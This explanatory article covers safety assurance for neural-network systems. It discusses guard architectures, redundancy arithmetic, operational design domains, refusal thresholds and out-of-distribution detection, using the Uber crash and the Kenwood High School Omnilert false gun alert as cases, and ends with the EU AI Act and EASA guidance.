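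In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby propose building critical systems on the assumption that the neural network will sometimes fail. They would surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that engineers can check by conventional means. Engineers who design aircraft controls mainly try to keep faults out, which requires understanding the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this approach infeasible for neural networks, because training sets the weights by trial and error and nobody can fully explain what the weights do.

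### Guards that need no classifier

A guard checks the system's behavior against a safety rule and takes over if the system is about to break the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A network may choose the route, but conventional navigation and guidance systems measure the aircraft's position and turn it back at the boundary. The aircraft therefore stays inside even if the network mislabels everything on the ground.

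In a nuclear power station, the ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if conditions drift towards a safety limit, and a third shuts the plant down if they cross it. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system alone. The second system is still useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple safeguard is enough. If a fence keeps cyclists off a driverless shuttle bus's track, the bus doesn't need to recognise them. But the operator then can't run the bus on ordinary streets, and may have wanted a driverless bus for that purpose.

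A guard protects only against the dangers it covers. Automatic emergency braking is a natural guard for a self-driving car, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that needed 37 categories to describe 5.9 million crashes by human drivers. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which current braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. Braking can also be dangerous. If a car's main software correctly identifies an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a guard that detects only an obstruction may brake hard in fast traffic.

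### When the guard also has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is a serious difficulty for their approach. A guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything on the car's list of nearby objects. But if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't be on the list, and the guard will approve the manoeuvre. A guard with its own network could check the scene again, but that network would have the same kind of weakness as the first. A guard without a network avoids that weakness but can recognise very little.

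A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates how much can depend on categories. An Uber self-driving car approached a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Bloomfield and Rushby list the labels that its software gave her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar |
| 5.2 | other | lidar |
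| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | lidar |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar |
| 1.5 | unknown | lidar |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar |

The car detected something in the road more than five seconds before it hit the woman, but the software never predicted her path because the labels kept changing. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining sensor data. They say better methods have replaced it, though nobody knows how to guarantee that these will work.

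Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a simpler, separate safety system that treats all solid objects alike and keeps a generous distance from them. It might have worked here, because a change of label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" would have made no difference. But such a system can't predict movement, so it will either slow down for every litter bin at the kerb or pass too close to some children.

Their compromise is to put this safety system, with its own sensors or perception software, between the main software and a conventional emergency brake. They would trust this middle layer only weakly. It is meant to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate, while the safety guarantee still depends on the brake.

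### Trusting the network itself

Other researchers try to justify trust in the network through careful training, analysis and testing. They list the hazards, collect training images that cover them, and look for evidence that the network has learned what it should. Adversarial training and certificates belong to this approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness" perspective.

Guards have difficulty with perception, which gives supporters of validation and retraining a good argument. If no simple instrument can detect the danger, safety depends on the network's accuracy, so developers should examine and improve the network. A more accurate network also triggers its guards less often. Waymo's record suggests that a car that relies heavily on networks can injure fewer people than human drivers do, although it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the networks rather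 than the rest of the car.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that methods for guaranteeing robustness work only on fairly simple systems, not on a self-driving car's object detector. They add that users most need accurate perception, not robustness. They also complain that supporters of this approach often underestimate the possible harm and the level of confidence it requires.

The two sides differ less than this suggests, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept careful training as good practice and describe a range of positions between the extremes. They disagree about how much a safety argument may assume about the network. The argument needs to assume almost nothing for an aircraft in a fixed block of airspace. But no simple instrument will reveal a tumour missed by a program that reads mammograms, so the argument there has to rely on the program's measured accuracy, another reader, or both.

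### Second channels and shared failures

A second reader or a second network is an obvious safeguard, and its value depends on how often both fail on the same image:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Suppose that each of the two channels fails on one in 1,000 images. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on one image in a million. If one in ten of each channel's failures is shared with the other, they fail together on about one in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Halving each channel's failure rate would cut the joint failure rate to a quarter if the failures were independent, but only to half if the shared proportion stayed at one in ten.

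Engineers have long used duplicate hardware successfully because two pumps seldom wear out at the same time. Software doesn't wear out. As Butler and Finelli explain, its faults are present from the start and cause failures when particular inputs trigger them. Two programs doing the same task receive those inputs at the same moment, and if an input is inherently hard, both may get it wrong even if their designs differ.

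Bloomfield and Rushby describe a real case that few developers would have anticipated. In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, and the impact pushed the person under a Cruise driverless taxi, which then dragged them several yards. Two perception systems trained by separate teams would probably both have lacked examples of such an accident.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that channels fail independently in systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a million images takes 3 million images without a joint failure. Testing the pair as a single system would take just as many, so the experiment doesn't reduce the testing needed. Weaker claims are more practical to test, since about 30,000 images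 without a joint failure would show with 95% confidence that joint failures are rarer than one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence or reveal signs that the channels aren't independent.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. Channel A does the full job and is too complex to be free of faults. Channel B can only bring the system to a safe state, such as stopping a train. B is so simple that it may have no faults, so the assessor estimates the chance that it has any fault instead of how often it fails.

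Let P_A be the chance that A fails dangerously on a given input, and P_B the chance that B is imperfect. The chance that the whole system fails is then at most P_A × P_B. Multiplying them is valid because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the input, so a hard input can't make B more likely to be imperfect. The true chance of failure may be lower, because an imperfect B won't necessarily fail every time A does.

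One gap remains. The engineers may have misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, in which case both channels could be wrong together. If C is the chance of such a common cause, the estimate becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

If P_A and P_B are both one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000. More than 90% of that comes from C, so further work on either channel would hardly reduce it. The British nuclear industry doesn't let anyone claim a value for C lower than one in 100,000.

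A second image classifier can't serve as channel B, because nobody could plausibly claim that it is perfect. The method also requires a safe state and a reliable way of noticing that A has failed. A fenced-in robot can have both, but a gun detector has neither. It has no safe state because staying silent is unsafe if there is a gun, and calling the police is unsafe if there isn't.

### Restricting the conditions of use

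A validation result is more relevant if the user runs the system only in conditions like those of the test. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which for a car might be motorways in dry weather.

Suppose a camera-trap classifier mislabels 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images, and a fifth of all images are taken at night. Its overall error rate is 1.08%. If a biologist uses it only by day, the rate falls to 0.1%, and every daytime test image is evidence of how it performs in actual use. A light meter can tell day from night. Even if it mistook one in 100 night images for daytime ones, the error rate would rise only to about 0.11%.

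Conventional instruments can also check a car's location and speed or the model of a scanner, but they can't determine whether the animal in a daytime photograph belongs to a species missing from the training images. Checking that requires interpreting the picture, as the classifier itself must.

Bloomfield and Rushby would divide the conditions of use more finely and give each part its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard could use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On an open highway, it could use cameras that look further ahead, process their images conventionally, and control the car's speed. A detector would recognise the current conditions and select the guard. They think this detector could conceivably work without a network, because its task seems simple, but they present it as a proposal, not a tested design.

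Knowing the conditions can also help to reject absurd labels. If a car's classifier detects a bicycle on a freeway, a second program could overrule the label because bicycles are not allowed there. The bicycle might be a picture painted on the back of a truck. But if someone really were cycling on the freeway, the same rule would overrule a correct label. The hand-written rule would then repeat the mistake of the network that couldn't recognise a cow on a beach, by relying too heavily on the setting to identify an object.

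A system must also do something safe when it leaves its permitted conditions. A program that sorts photographs can stop, but a car that drives into fog at 60 miles an hour has to slow down and find somewhere to pull over while in the conditions its developers had excluded.

The limits themselves may be wrong, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching for minor violations, which can reveal many problems before anyone is hurt. If cars are supposed to stay a metre away from pedestrians, frequent breaches by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest a design flaw. But if a car measures the distance with its own perception system, it records no breach when it passes close to a pedestrian it never detected.

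### Declining to answer

A classifier can also leave doubtful images unlabelled and pass them to a person, which is called selective prediction. The simplest version sets a threshold on confidence. Its performance is described by coverage, the share of images the classifier labels, and the error rate among those labels. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. Conformal prediction can be used in a similar way, by passing an image to a person when its prediction set contains several labels.

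The ten-class network in *ShiftGuard* labeled 92.4% of its images correctly, and a correct label had higher confidence than a wrong one in 92.3% of comparisons. If the confidences of correct and wrong labels followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 10% of the correct labels would also reject about 77% of the wrong ones. About 15% of images would go unlabeled, and the error rate on the rest would fall from 7.6% to about 2.1%.

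Refusal helps far less on images that the network classifies poorly. On the satellite pictures in *ViLU*, CLIP was right 35.8% of the time, and one measure of confidence ranked correct labels above wrong ones in only 64.1% of comparisons. By the same calculation, a threshold that refused 10% of the correct labels would catch only 22% of the errors. About 61% of the remaining answers would be wrong, compared with 64% without refusals.

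Low confidence is a weak sign that an object belongs to none of the listed classes, so researchers have developed detectors for unfamiliar images. Some use the network's internal features, and others measure the distance to the training images. The 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compared many of them on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the unfamiliar images were clearly different, such as close-ups of textures, a leading detector rated a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one about 96% of the time, compared with about 85% for confidence alone. When the unfamiliar images showed objects similar to ImageNet's classes, the detector was right about 78% of the time and confidence alone about 76%.

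If a detector's outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 78% and refuses 5% of familiar images would catch about 29% of unfamiliar ones. One that scores 96% would catch about 80% at the same refusal rate. Later methods have raised both scores, but unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones remain much harder to detect than those that don't. They are also more likely to appear in use, because a camera in a wood is more likely to capture a species of deer that isn't on the classifier's list than a close-up of a brick wall.

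When unfamiliar images are rare, most refusals can be unnecessary. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that refuses 5% of familiar images produces about 50 unnecessary refusals for each unfamiliar image that arrives, and someone has to deal with all of them. A threshold also gives little protection against an attacker who knows about it, because a deliberate attack can make the network assign high confidence to the wrong label, and the image is then not refused.

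### Human review at Kenwood High School

Alarms and refused images usually go to a person. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automatic systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely, a problem known as automation bias. People can also hold on to a first impression when the correct information is in front of them. In 1989, a British Midland aircraft crashed, killing 47 people, after its pilots shut down the wrong engine. Smoke in the cabin had misled them, although several instruments showed which engine had failed.

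An incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025 shows how an error can get past human review even when the reviewers do their job. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches security camera footage for guns. The company's staff review possible weapons before passing an alert to the school district (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilert?*). According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff in the district then validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts only for their information.

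That evening, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with teammates after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
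| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns on Allen, The Banner reports. He told WMAR that "like eight cop cars" had come (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. According to The Banner's account of the findings, the cancellation did not stop the police because the principal missed it at first. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal saw it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

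Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Any of them who missed the cancellation could have called for help. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 14%. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and holding training twice a year. The district said it would adopt these recommendations. School officials said they had trained principals before switching the system on, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because the officials had no attendance records.

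The false alert involved more than the crisp packet itself. The inspector general found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and that he was holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties played a part, and the company had mentioned the lighting on the bag. The alert was false whichever of these features mattered most, because there was no gun.

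The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule out bias because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a network can pick up a substitute for race even if developers remove race from the data. Comparing false alarm rates for students with different skin tones would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the grandfather also asked.

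According to Matthews, the investigation found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 led to a justified call. The system's safety therefore depended almost entirely on people dismissing alerts and on their decisions taking effect. The software wasn't wrong in all the other cases, because some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

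Four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the following allegations from their complaint, which no court has yet decided. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapons, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

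The complaint also alleges that the software had given a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that is accurate, it is another example of high confidence in a wrong label. The complaint further alleges that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. The inspector general's figure doesn't quite support this, because an alert that needs no police response isn't always a misidentified object.

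*Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, says the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The company Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review.

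That defence is plausible only if the design does not include the human review. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many serious accidents happen when parts that each work correctly interact in unexpected ways, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. At Kenwood, the reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, but their cancellation only sent another message and did not prevent a telephone call to the police.

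An app that displays cancellations clearly would help a principal see them, but someone would still have to notice. The lawyers also recommend recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and making dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. These steps could stop the response even if the principal missed the cancellation. They would work only if the caller or the dispatcher connected the call to the alert, and at Kenwood the officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

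Reviewers also can't correct a missed detection, because the system sends them no alert. Matthews reports another lawsuit, over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. A student injured there alleges that Omnilert's technology was running but failed to identify the gunman's handgun before the shooting. No court has established this either. To catch such a miss, a person would have to watch the footage that the system didn't flag, which is the work that schools buy the system to avoid.

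### What European regulators ask

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires suitable measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. It sets no minimum score or perturbation budget, so the appropriate level depends on technical standards and the supplier's own judgement.

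The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and some police work. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

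Article 14 requires that human supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The reviewers at Kenwood could override the alert, but that had no effect on the telephone call. It isn't clear that a school gun detector would fall under these rules, because the entry for education covers programs that watch for prohibited behaviour during tests and doesn't mention weapons.

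The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed instructions. The second edition of its machine learning guidance, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and leaves more independent systems for later. EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain, show that the training and test data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay within it during use. The guidance also covers how the crew will understand and supervise the system. Where applicants can't fully explain how a network works, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, which could include a conventional backup. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal specifications based on the guidance.
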